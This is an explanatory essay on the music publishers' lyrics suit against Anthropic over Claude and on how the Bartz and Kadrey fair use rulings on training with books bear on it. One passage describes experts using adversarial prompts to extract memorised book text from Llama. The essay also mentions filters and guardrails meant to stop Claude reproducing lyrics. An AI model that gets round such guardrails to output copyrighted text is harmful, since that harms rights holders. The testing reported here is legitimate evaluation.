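# How the Bartz and Kadrey fair use rulings bear on the Claude song lyrics case

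## What was Judge Lee asked to decide?

In October 2023 three groups of music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, sued the AI company Anthropic for copyright infringement in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*. They complain that Anthropic trained Claude, its family of large language models, on their lyrics, and that Claude then gave those lyrics to users. Anthropic's main defence is fair use, a doctrine of US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. In June 2025 two judges of the federal court for the Northern District of California, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta*, accepted that defence for training models on books. A third judge of the same court, Eumi Lee, is hearing the lyrics case. In spring 2026 both sides asked her to decide the central questions without a trial, and by early December she had not ruled.

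### The songs and the training text

A music publisher manages songwriters' copyrights in the words and music of songs, as opposed to recordings of them. It grants licences and collects royalties. The plaintiffs are eight publishers from the three groups. Judge Lee noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) that they own or control rights in millions of compositions. The case covers the lyrics to 499 of them, the "works in suit" (Lee's order has 500, but both sides now use 499). The musicians whose songs are at issue include Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Company Anthropic Wins Early Round in Music Publishers' Copyright Case* (2025).

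The publishers first sued in Tennessee. In June 2024, a judge there held that a few Anthropic employees working from home in the state did not give the court jurisdiction, as Law360 reported in *Music Industry's AI Suit Will Play In California After Transfer* (2024). The case moved to the court in California that later issued both book rulings. Appeals from that court go to the Ninth Circuit.

To train a language model, a developer collects a very large amount of text and has the model repeatedly predict what comes next, adjusting the model's internal numbers as it goes. Collecting the text means copying it, which raises the copyright question. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion asking judge to rule* (2026) gives the publishers' account of how Anthropic collected its text. They say the company used web crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages and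 save their text, and collections assembled by others, including Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and The Pile, a dataset for training language models. Lyrics are all over the web, partly because the publishers license them to lyric sites and search engines, so they were collected along with everything else. Anthropic likewise says that lyrics were simply part of the web text it collected, according to the summary of its brief in PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

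Anthropic has formally admitted that at least one Claude model trained on a dataset containing the lyrics to at least 100 of the works. It does not deny that the publishers' lyrics are in the training data, and it never sought a licence from them. The publishers allege that Anthropic copied all 499. Part of their evidence is that Claude produced the lyrics to every one of the songs, word for word or nearly so, when their investigators asked for them, according to Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026).

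Pirated books mattered a good deal in *Bartz* but play no such part in this case. In August 2024 the publishers persuaded the court not to link their case with *Bartz* by arguing that their lyrics came from different sources, namely Common Crawl, YouTube, social media sites and licensed lyric aggregators. A year later they tried to add claims about books that Anthropic had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Anthropic objected in *Defendant's Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Extend Case Deadlines* (2025) that this would turn a case about 499 lyrics into one about potentially millions of books. The publishers then brought the BitTorrent claims in a second suit, filed in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it covers more than 20,000 works and seeks over $3 billion. Judge Lee has that suit too, but the motions discussed here concern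 only the first.

### Fair use and the burden of proof

The owner of a copyright holds a set of exclusive rights, including the rights to reproduce the work, to distribute and display it, and to prepare derivative works such as translations and remixes. Anyone who does these things without permission infringes, unless an exception applies. Fair use is the broadest exception. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act a fair use "is not an infringement of copyright", so a defendant who proves it owes nothing, even after admitting to every copy. Congress gave criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of purposes that may qualify, and told courts to consider four factors:

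1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Under this heading courts ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a purpose or has a character different from the original's.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Creative works get more protection than factual ones, and the Ninth Circuit placed song lyrics at the core of copyright protection in *Leadsinger v. BMG Music Publishing* (2008).
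3. The amount of the work that the defendant used, in proportion to the whole. The publishers say that Anthropic took all or nearly all of each lyric.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value. Courts look past the defendant's own conduct and ask what would happen to that market if everybody did the same.

Courts weigh these factors together in light of copyright's purpose, which leaves judges a lot of discretion. In the AI cases, the parties have argued mostly about the first and fourth factors.

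The publishers must prove that they own the copyrights and that Anthropic copied the works. If they do, Anthropic must prove that the copying was fair, a rule the Ninth Circuit stated without qualification in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020). In theory, then, a gap in the evidence about markets should hurt Anthropic more than the publishers.

A judge may grant summary judgment, a ruling without trial, when no important fact is in real dispute and the law favours one side. Fair use suits such rulings because the parties often agree about what the defendant did and disagree only about whether it was fair use. The Supreme Court held in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that a jury may find the underlying facts, but that whether those facts amount to fair use is a legal question for judges. Alsup and Chhabria both ruled at this stage. If the evidence on an important fact conflicts, such as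 whether AI lyrics have cost the publishers any income, Judge Lee has to leave that fact for trial. She does not have to choose between the two sides' motions, and may grant one in part or deny both.

### Campbell and Warhol

Both sides build their arguments on two Supreme Court decisions. The first, *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), concerned a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" by the rap group 2 Live Crew. The Court held that a commercial parody can be fair use and sent the case back to the lower courts to develop the facts further. It described a transformative use as one that adds something new, with a further purpose or different character, and reasoned that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial nature should count against it. It also said that a commercial use that merely duplicates the original and replaces it in the market is likely to cause the kind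 of harm the fourth factor covers.

*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) narrowed the idea of transformation. Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and after his death his foundation licensed one to a magazine publisher. The Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith, who also licensed her photographs of Prince to magazines. A new meaning or look alone was not enough. If the original and the later use have the same or a highly similar purpose, and the later use is commercial, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification. The Court ruled only on that factor and that licence, so much about other kinds of copying remained open to argument.

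Anthropic argues that its use of lyrics has a "further purpose", a phrase it takes from *Campbell*. MLex's *Claude transforms music lyrics it learned from, Anthropic says in US case* (2026) reports on the filing, in which the company says this purpose is to give Claude the ability to reason, explain, code and create by training it on lyrics and billions of other works. The publishers reply that *Warhol* requires a court to look at the specific use of the specific work, so Judge Lee should consider what Anthropic did with song lyrics and disregard what it did with the rest of the internet. Much depends on which description of "the use" she adopts, since almost nobody would say that writing computer code and selling song lyrics share a purpose.

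### What each side wants

The publishers moved first, on 23 March 2026, and asked for two rulings. The first is that Anthropic committed prima facie direct infringement of all 499 works, meaning infringement that stands unless a defence defeats it. For this, the publishers must show that they own or control valid copyrights and that Anthropic copied the lyrics, which they say it did both in training Claude and in Claude's output. The second is that fair use fails as a defence for either the training or the output. With the motion, they filed a 47-page statement of 218 facts they consider undisputed. The motion is "partial" because granting it would not finish the case. Damages would still be undecided, as would Anthropic's many other defences, which the publishers call meritless but did not ask Lee to rule on.

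Anthropic filed its own motion on 20 April, combined with its opposition to the publishers' motion. It wants the judge to throw out all the claims, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026). On training, it asks her to hold that the use of the lyrics was transformative fair use, citing *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. On outputs, according to PayAuthors' summary, Anthropic first argues that the direct infringer is the person who typed the prompt. This argument relies on the volitional conduct rule, under which a direct infringer must itself cause the copying. Anthropic adds that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in evidence, and that it has long had guardrails that stop Claude from reproducing lyrics. It also seeks judgment on a claim that it removed copyright notices and similar identifying information from the lyrics.

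The training and output claims therefore raise different questions. Copies made in training stay inside Anthropic's systems, unseen by users. Anthropic does not deny making such copies, so the training claim depends almost entirely on fair use. Outputs reach the public and also involve the rights to distribute and display the lyrics and to make derivative works from them. For outputs, Judge Lee has to decide who did the copying before she considers any defence, and the publishers say no defence is available for lyrics Claude repeats. She could find that the training was fair use but that some of the outputs infringe.

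The publishers want training and outputs considered more closely together. They contend that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that it could answer requests for lyrics, which would make the outputs evidence of the training's purpose. They also point to synthetic lyrics, which are new lyrics written by a model that do not copy any one song, as competition that the training made possible. Anthropic answers that it used the text to teach its models the patterns of language and did not aim to reproduce lyrics. How far the book rulings can help Anthropic also depends on this disagreement. The publishers stress that the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* showed no infringing output, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026).

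### From the motions to the hearing

In their original complaint, the publishers alleged that Anthropic was liable for Claude's outputs both as a direct infringer and, through claims of contributory and vicarious infringement, for copying by Claude's users. Contributory infringement requires that a defendant know of someone else's infringement and either contribute materially to it or induce it. Vicarious infringement requires the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement. Judge Lee dismissed the contributory and vicarious claims in March 2025, the same week she refused the publishers a preliminary injunction, but she allowed the publishers to revise them. In October 2025 she let the revised claims go forward.

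Six months later, on 19 April 2026, the publishers told Anthropic that they would not pursue either claim. The next day, the day of Anthropic's motion, they filed Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026). "With prejudice" means that they cannot bring the claims again. They gave no reason in the notice, and Anthropic, which wanted a judgment on both claims, had declined to agree to the withdrawal. The argument about volitional conduct now matters more, because if Lee accepts that users do the copying when Claude prints a lyric, the publishers have no claim left in this case that would hold Anthropic responsible for that copying.

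The withdrawal also disrupted the timetable. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026), which Judge Lee issued on 24 April, points out that a plaintiff in federal court must amend the complaint to drop individual claims and cannot do so by notice. She had meanwhile taken on two newer lyrics cases against Anthropic that overlapped with the first, the publishers' BitTorrent suit and one by the music company BMG. She paused all three for about 90 days, apart from some specified filings, and moved the hearing on the two motions from 15 July to 21 October. Neither side had asked for such a pause. Anthropic had asked her to stay only the BitTorrent suit, indefinitely, and she refused. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic I Second Amended Complaint* (2026) records that by 21 May the publishers had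 filed a second amended complaint without the secondary claims.

The case page at ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog whose author took part in one of the briefs for Anthropic, lists six proposed amicus briefs, which are filings by non-parties who want to inform the court. Two support the publishers, one from music industry and artists' groups and the other from the Authors Guild and associations of book, news and journal publishers. The four supporting Anthropic come from copyright law professors, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two sets of technology groups. The parties' final briefs were due in August and September, and Judge Lee heard argument on 21 October as planned.

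## Why did Judge Alsup find training on books fair in Bartz v. Anthropic?

In his *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 23 June 2025), Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair. He reasoned that the company had used them to build a system that writes new text, and that no copies of them had reached the public. He also held that Anthropic had no right to the millions of pirated books it had stored, and that part of the ruling led to a $1.5 billion settlement.

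### The books and the central library

Andrea Bartz, a novelist, and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024 over nine of their books. The company had begun its book collection with pirated copies. Early in 2021 Ben Mann, one of its founders, downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 books. That June he took at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from another, Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog".

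Anthropic later grew less comfortable with training on pirated books, though it kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey asked major publishers about licences for AI training but let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of print books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

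Anthropic put the pirated and scanned files into a central "research library" that it planned to keep permanently. Engineers picked sets of books from it to train particular models. They made a working copy of each book, removed page numbers and similar clutter, and converted the text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for short strings of characters. Training required further copies, so many that Anthropic said even estimating the number would be impractical. The authors argued that the finished model also held a compressed copy of each book and could have reproduced it.

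Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, so Alsup had to read the evidence in the authors' favour. He therefore assumed, without deciding, that the models had memorised the books, that Anthropic had chosen them for the quality of their writing, and that AI would lead to a flood of competing works. This makes his legal conclusion broader, because he held that the training was fair even if all of this was true. It also means that he made no findings about how AI affects authors' sales.

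### How the judge divided up the copying

A court has to identify a use before it can decide whether that use is fair. Anthropic argued that it had copied the books only to train language models, and that this purpose justified every copy along the way. The authors argued that building the library was a separate use, and Alsup agreed. Under *Warhol*, he wrote, a use is judged by what the copier did with the work, regardless of intent. Anthropic had not trained on every book it downloaded, and it had kept books after deciding never to train on them again. Alsup therefore applied the four fair use factors separately to the training copies, the scans of purchased books and the pirated library copies.

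| Factor | Training copies | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount used | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market | For fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Judge Alsup approved the scanning because it replaced paper books that Anthropic had bought with digital versions, without increasing the number of copies. This reason was narrower than the one Anthropic wanted him to adopt, that the scanning served training. Anthropic destroyed each paper book as it made the scan, and there was no evidence that it had shared the scans with outsiders. It gained only shelf space and the ability to search, and Alsup did not think copyright owners had a right to charge for those.

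In ruling against Anthropic on the pirated copies, Alsup quoted the company's own lawyer: "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take any textbook you want. Anthropic had downloaded books that it could have bought, and each download displaced demand for a book, "copy for copy". Buying the same title later would not undo the infringement, though it might affect the damages. Alsup also doubted that a developer could ever justify downloading such a book from a pirate site, even if it trained on the copy at once and then deleted it. He said he did not need to decide the case on that rule, so his comment is dictum, a statement not needed for the result, which carries less weight with other judges.

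Alsup found the training fair even though Anthropic had trained some models on portions of the pirated collections, because he judged the training copies by what the company did with them. He did not decide whether the copies engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training were fair. He wrote that Anthropic had given too little information about those copies, and he held that against the company.

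### Purpose, nature and amount

Alsup wrote that Anthropic used the books to map statistical relationships between pieces of text, so that a finished model could take in new text and respond as a person might. He called this use "quintessentially transformative". The authors raised three objections to that view.

The plaintiffs first argued that training a model is like teaching a person to read and write, and that they should be able to refuse permission for it. Alsup accepted the comparison but thought it helped Anthropic. He wrote that people may have to pay to get a book, but that it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing. The comparison leaves out an important difference, since Anthropic made many copies and a person can read a book without copying it. Alsup answered that any copies the training process reasonably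 required shared its transformative purpose.

The authors also objected that Anthropic's models had memorised their creative expression, which copyright protects, as well as facts and ideas, which it does not. Alsup replied that Claude had not reproduced any of this expression for users. It had given them grammar, composition and style drawn from thousands of works. He compared Claude to someone who memorises the modern classics and then writes in a blend of their styles, which does not infringe copyright.

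Finally, the plaintiffs argued that the law should not let computers do everything people may do, and cited *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025). A judge in Delaware had rejected fair use for Ross, which used copyrighted legal material to train a search tool for court opinions. Alsup pointed out that the tool did not write anything new and competed directly with Thomson Reuters's own search service. That ruling may not stand in its present form. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, heard argument in June 2026. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges spent much of the time on whether Ross had built a market substitute and whether its use was transformative.

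The second fair use factor, the nature of the books, was the only one Alsup counted against training. All nine books, including the nonfiction, contained creative expression, and he accepted that Anthropic had selected them for it. He gave this factor little weight because he thought it mainly helps a court assess the others.

Two facts about the amount used favoured the authors. Anthropic had copied whole books, and it could have trained its models without these particular ones. Alsup answered the first point by relying on the Google Books litigation, in which an appeals court allowed Google to scan entire books for a search tool that showed users only snippets. That court gave more weight to how much text the public could see than to how much Google had copied. Alsup found the second point stronger, but the legal test is whether copying was reasonably necessary, which is easier to meet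 than strict necessity. A model needs billions of words, and even a training set made up mostly of other text would have needed hundreds of thousands of books. He concluded that if it was reasonable to use that many, using any one of them was about as reasonable as using any other.

### Why competition from new works did not count

The authors argued that language models would lead to an explosion of works competing with theirs, such as other accounts of the same events and novels of the same kind. Alsup assumed that this was true, but wrote that their complaint was no different from a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works".

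The argument distinguishes between losing a reader to a copy and losing one to a competing book. Someone who gets a free copy of a Bartz thriller, or a close imitation of it, has obtained her expression without paying her. If that reader buys a different thriller instead, Bartz still loses the sale, but nobody has taken anything she owns, because copyright doesn't give her a claim on the demand for thrillers. Alsup cited *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a company to copy code from Sega's video games to learn how to make its own games work on Sega's console. He wrote that copyright exists to encourage new works, not to protect authors from competition.

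Under this reasoning, the number of competing works does not matter. If one competing novel by a former pupil is not the kind of harm that the fourth factor covers, neither are a million novels written with Claude. Evidence of lost sales would not have helped the authors either, unless they could trace the losses to copies or close imitations of their books. Two days later, Judge Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren. He preferred the theory of market dilution, which treats a flood of new works as a harm in itself.

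### Why lost licence fees did not count

The authors also claimed that Anthropic had harmed their market by depriving them of fees for the use of their books in training. Alsup noted that Turvey might have reached agreements with publishers if he had kept talking to them, as another large technology company soon did with one publisher. Anthropic replied that negotiating with so many rights holders would cost more than the licences were worth to it, and that it would either stop dealing with them or stop developing the technology. The evidence could support either account, so Alsup again assumed that the authors were right and that a market for training licences could develop. Even so, he held that such a market was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit".

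Alsup faced a familiar problem of circular reasoning. Anyone who relies on fair use could have offered to pay for permission, so if the missing payment always counted as harm, the fourth factor would go against every defendant. Courts avoid this by counting only the fees for uses that the copyright owner has a right to control. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), which the authors relied on, an oil company's researchers had photocopied articles from scientific journals, and the court counted the lost fees because publishers were already licensing that kind of copying. Alsup distinguished the case because the right to make those copies belonged to the publishers, whereas he thought authors could not expect to control the use of their books for training.

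Judge Alsup disregarded the lost fees, however large they might have been, because he had found training transformative under the first factor. A judge who thought a particular kind of training less transformative would have to consider them.

### "A different case"

The authors challenged only what went into the models and did not claim that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their books. Anthropic had placed software between the model and the user to filter both requests and answers. On the evidence before Alsup, a model might have been able to recite a book, but the recited text never reached Claude's users. He compared the filtering software to the limits that kept Google's search tool from becoming a way to read whole books for free.

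Judge Alsup relied repeatedly on the fact that no infringing output had reached the public. It was his answer to the objection about memorised expression, and under the third factor it made the copying of whole books "especially reasonable". Under the fourth, he noted the authors' concession that training had not led to exact copies or infringing imitations reaching the public, and added, "If that were not so, this would be a different case." He had made the same remark under the first factor, and both times he said the authors could bring such a case if the facts changed. The music publishers now say theirs is such a case.

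Alsup did not say how a case with infringing outputs would come out. He might have found the training itself unfair, or he might equally have treated the outputs as separate infringements and left the training ruling alone, since he had insisted throughout on judging each use by itself. Three of the four factors favoured Anthropic, and he relied partly on the absence of infringing outputs in discussing each of the three, so the training ruling is hard to separate from that fact.

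### The settlement

Anthropic still faced a trial in December 2025 over the pirated library, and Alsup had allowed the authors to sue on behalf of a large class of copyright owners. The company asked the Ninth Circuit to intervene before trial. In August, Alsup refused to pause the case while that request was pending, writing that Anthropic wanted a "sweeping rule" that AI companies may pirate books without accounting for what they do with them, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial*. The two sides agreed to settle later that month.

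The authors' lawyers announced the terms on 5 September 2025 in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each book, and destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. The final list has 482,460 works, far fewer than the seven million downloads, because many downloads were duplicates and the class covered only books with a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, or about $72 billion for the whole list. The authors also had reasons to settle, since they could have lost at trial or waited years for appeals to finish.

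Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval and then retired. His successor, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved it on 20 July 2026 and dismissed the suit for good, so the Ninth Circuit will not review Alsup's fair use ruling in this case. By then, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works. Others had opted out, and Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) notes that some of them are suing Anthropic separately. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three appeals filed by early September, two by law firms that want a share of the legal fees and one by a class member unhappy with the terms. According to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first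 payments were expected in the week of 23 November.

Class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading and copying of the listed books, including copying for training. They kept any claims about Claude's outputs, past or future, and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic received no licence for future training, and it stated in the agreement that none of its commercially released models had trained on the LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror files. A book qualified only if Anthropic had downloaded it from one of those two libraries, but no model needed to have trained on it. Owners of books that Anthropic had only bought and scanned received nothing. The $3,000 is therefore a poor guide to what a training licence is worth.

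## Why did Judge Chhabria rule for Meta in Kadrey and still warn AI developers?

Judge Chhabria ruled on 25 June 2025, two days after Alsup. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) held that Meta's use of thirteen authors' books to train its Llama models was fair, because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that it would harm the market for those books. Chhabria also wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission will probably be illegal in most cases. He thought AI models could flood the markets for the works they were trained on, and that plaintiffs who proved this would often win.

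### The authors, the books and Llama

The thirteen plaintiffs are mostly famous fiction writers. They include Junot Díaz and Andrew Sean Greer, who have both won Pulitzer Prizes for novels, and the comedian Sarah Silverman, who wrote a memoir. Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023. About two-thirds of the training text for the first two versions came from Common Crawl, the web archive that also figures in the lyrics case. But Meta's engineers particularly wanted books, which are long, well written and consistent in style, and so are good for teaching a model to handle long passages.

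Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But most publishers did not hold AI training rights, which stayed with individual authors, and only one publisher named a price. In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen to test whether its books would improve Llama, planning to license them or similar works if they did. The following spring, after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, Meta decided to train on the pirated copies. It dropped the licensing talks after confirming that LibGen held most of the books that certain publishers could have offered. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several pirate libraries. In all, Meta acquired at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

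Both sides asked for summary judgment on the copying. Meta did not dispute that it had reproduced the books, so the outcome depended on fair use.

### How much of the books Llama could reproduce

Meta had given its Llama models extra training to stop them from repeating copyrighted text. Experts for both sides then tried to extract the plaintiffs' books with adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model repeat its training data. Meta's expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks) from the books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens out of the model most prone to repetition, but in only 60% of her tests, and she testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books.

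Meta had better evidence on this point than Anthropic, which had relied on filters in *Bartz*. The experts' tests in *Kadrey* showed that Meta's models themselves would produce very little of the text.

### Transformative use and the first three factors

Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative. People read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education, whereas they use Llama to edit emails, translate passages and write skits, among other things. The difference was hard to deny because several of the plaintiffs had testified that they used language models themselves, for example to find recipes or get tax advice.

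Some copyright professors who supported the authors argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, and so for the same purpose. Chhabria thought the two were too different, since no person reads by guessing missing words billions or trillions of times. Training also produces a tool that anyone can use to create new work, while teaching a person with a book benefits one reader.

The authors argued that Llama only repackaged their writing, since it could imitate it. Chhabria answered that copyright does not protect style and that the tests had shown no repackaging. He added in a footnote that if a developer designed a model to produce works that compete with those it was trained on, the training could be less transformative than it was for a general-purpose model like Llama, though probably still somewhat transformative. "Transformativeness isn't an on-off switch," he wrote.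 He saw no sign that Meta had built Llama to write competing books.

Chhabria also considered Meta's commercial purpose and its downloading of books from pirate libraries under the first factor, but neither changed the result. Llama is free to download, but Meta expected its generative AI business to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, so the use was commercial, which weighed against Meta. Chhabria rejected both the authors' argument that the piracy alone should defeat fair use and Meta's argument that it was irrelevant. He judged the downloads by their ultimate purpose, training, whereas Alsup had treated Anthropic's stored library as a separate use. The piracy could still have counted against Meta if the downloads had helped the pirate libraries, for example by earning them advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence of that.

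The second factor favoured the authors. Meta argued that it had used the books only for statistics about language, which nobody owns. Chhabria replied that those statistics describe word choice, word order and syntax, which are how writers express themselves. Like Alsup, he gave the factor little weight. The third factor favoured Meta, even though it had copied whole books, because a whole book trains a model better than half of one and users could not get the text back out. He noted that the point about better training would count against Meta under the fourth factor, since a better-trained model is also better at writing books that compete with the originals.

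### Why that did not end the inquiry

Meta suggested that such a transformative use should more or less settle the case. Chhabria thought this gave the first factor too much importance. The Supreme Court had called market harm "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use" in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). He explained that market harm matters so much because copyright exists to give people a reason to create, and copying that destroys the market for their work removes that reason, so even a highly transformative use can be unfair.

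Chhabria weighed the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use, somewhat in Meta's favour. He wrote that when this factor strongly favours the defendant, plaintiffs will generally have to win "decisively" on the fourth, the effect on the market for their works. He identified at least three market harms they might try to show: regurgitation, lost licence fees and market dilution.

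#### Regurgitation

A model regurgitates when it outputs text from its training data word for word or nearly so. If Llama could generate significant portions of the plaintiffs' books, or text similar enough to infringe, people could read that output instead of buying the books. The plaintiffs made this argument, but their own expert's tests contradicted it. For comparison, Chhabria cited the Google Books case, in which the appeals court found no significant harm even though users could see as much as 16% of a book in scattered snippets.

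He did not treat that percentage as a safe limit. He noted that a continuous passage of the same length would raise a different question, and even a short extract can matter if it is the heart of the work. Fifty words, a negligible part of a novel, could be the entire chorus of a song.

#### Lost licence fees

The authors argued almost entirely, on the fourth factor, that Meta's free copying damaged the market for licensing their books for training. They said they would have been open to granting such licences, but none of them had ever sold one or received a request for one. The two sides argued at length about whether a market existed or would develop.

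Chhabria held that the answer made no difference. Like Alsup, he thought counting such fees would be circular. He relied on *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School* (2020), in which the Ninth Circuit refused to count lost fees for a transformative use. As in *Bartz*, the licensing theory failed because the judge had found the use transformative under the first factor.

Chhabria still expected a market for licensing books to AI developers to grow. Meta had warned that a ruling against it would stop the development of language models. Chhabria called this "nonsense", because where training is not fair use, developers can buy licences or use books that are out of copyright. He reasoned that if books are as valuable as Meta claimed, Meta would pay for them, and publishers would find ways to gather the necessary rights from their authors. However, he did not accept the loss of licence fees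 as a reason to rule for authors.

### How market dilution works

The third theory is that books written with a language model can hurt authors' sales even if they copy nothing. People can use a model to write books much faster and with far less creative effort, then sell them or give them away. Some readers will choose these over books by human authors, and other human-written books will go unnoticed in crowded online shops. Authors then earn less and have less reason to write. Chhabria called this market dilution, or indirect substitution, and thought it was the most promising argument the plaintiffs could have made.

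To prove this harm, Chhabria wrote, a plaintiff must compare the actual market with one in which developers had not trained their models on copyrighted books. Comparing sales before and after language models appeared is not enough, because a model trained only on public domain works might also write books that compete with human ones. The plaintiff has to show how much the copyrighted training material adds to the harm. Chhabria expected the difference to be considerable in most cases, because the record contained plenty of evidence that training on books makes models more creative and better at producing long texts.

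Meta and the law professors on its side objected that a model's output legally harms an author only if it infringes. Chhabria disagreed. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court had said that the fourth factor covers only harm from substitution. A parody or a harsh review can reduce a book's sales, but that harm doesn't count because people don't read either one in place of the book. In Chhabria's view, a reader who buys an AI-written romance novel instead of a human-written one is substituting one for the other.

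Meta also cited *Sega v. Accolade*, as Alsup had, to argue that competition from new works is legitimate. Chhabria thought that case depended on what the copier had gained. Accolade's own games did not benefit from the creative expression in the code it had copied, but a language model benefits from the expression in the books because it learns from the way their authors chose and arranged words. He wrote that competition that draws on that expression was not legitimate in the sense the Ninth Circuit had meant.

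No earlier court had decided a fair use case on this ground, and Chhabria explained why. Courts had usually compared one original with one later work, which could draw away only a few buyers unless it was close to a copy. Other cases involved digital tools such as Google Books, which at most gave users access to the originals. A language model can generate "literally millions of secondary works", and he thought judges had to take account of that change. The weakness of this answer is that it treats a difference in quantity as a difference in kind. If the law tolerates one competing romance novel, someone has to decide how many are too many. Chhabria offered no figure and left the question to the evidence in each case.

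### Which works he thought most exposed

Chhabria thought the risk of dilution was greatest for works that people buy for their function, without much interest in who made them. A model that could report current events accurately might badly damage the market for print news, and one that could write about gardening might do the same to the market for gardening books. He also thought images, magazine articles, and ordinary romance and spy novels were vulnerable.

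Readers who want a particular author are much less likely to accept a substitute. Chhabria doubted that AI would cost Agatha Christie many sales, but worried that it could prevent "the next Agatha Christie" from being noticed. He thought Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* was probably safe, while lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson were not. He was less sure that AI would hurt memoirs, since people read them because of who wrote them.

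This was awkward for the plaintiffs, most of whom were famous novelists and so among the authors Chhabria considered least at risk. He listed songs among the things AI could produce in "endless amounts", but he did not say how much at risk songwriters are.

### Why the authors' evidence failed

The authors did not mention dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. When Meta pointed out that they had no evidence of lost sales, they referred briefly to an expert report that discussed articles about AI-written books "flooding Amazon". Chhabria found that this left four questions unanswered:

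1. Could Llama write such books, or would it be able to soon? The articles showed only that some language model could.
2. Did the AI-written books compete with the plaintiffs' books? The authors had not analysed the market for any of their titles, such as Silverman's memoir or Rachel Louise Snyder's book on domestic violence.
3. How much did the competition reduce sales, and was the effect likely to grow?
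4. How would the threat to the plaintiffs' sales differ if developers could not copy their books?

Meta, by contrast, had an expert who studied sales after the release of Llama 3 and found no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' books or on others in the training data. The study covered only a short period, and Chhabria accepted that it did not rule out future harm.

The defendant has to prove fair use, and Chhabria admitted that this burden complicated his analysis. But he held that once a defendant offers evidence that there is no market harm, a plaintiff must answer with evidence to avoid losing the factor, and the authors had answered with speculation. A gap in the record can therefore hurt a copyright owner even though the defendant bears the burden of proof.

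The plaintiffs replied that a court may infer harm without data, as an appeals court in New York had done in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024). The Internet Archive had let people download complete copies of books for free, so the court only had to infer that some of them would otherwise have paid. Chhabria thought the case against Meta required more inferences. He would have had to infer that people could and would use Llama to write competing books, that readers would buy those books, that they would buy them instead of the plaintiffs' own, and that training on copyrighted works had made Llama meaningfully better at writing them.

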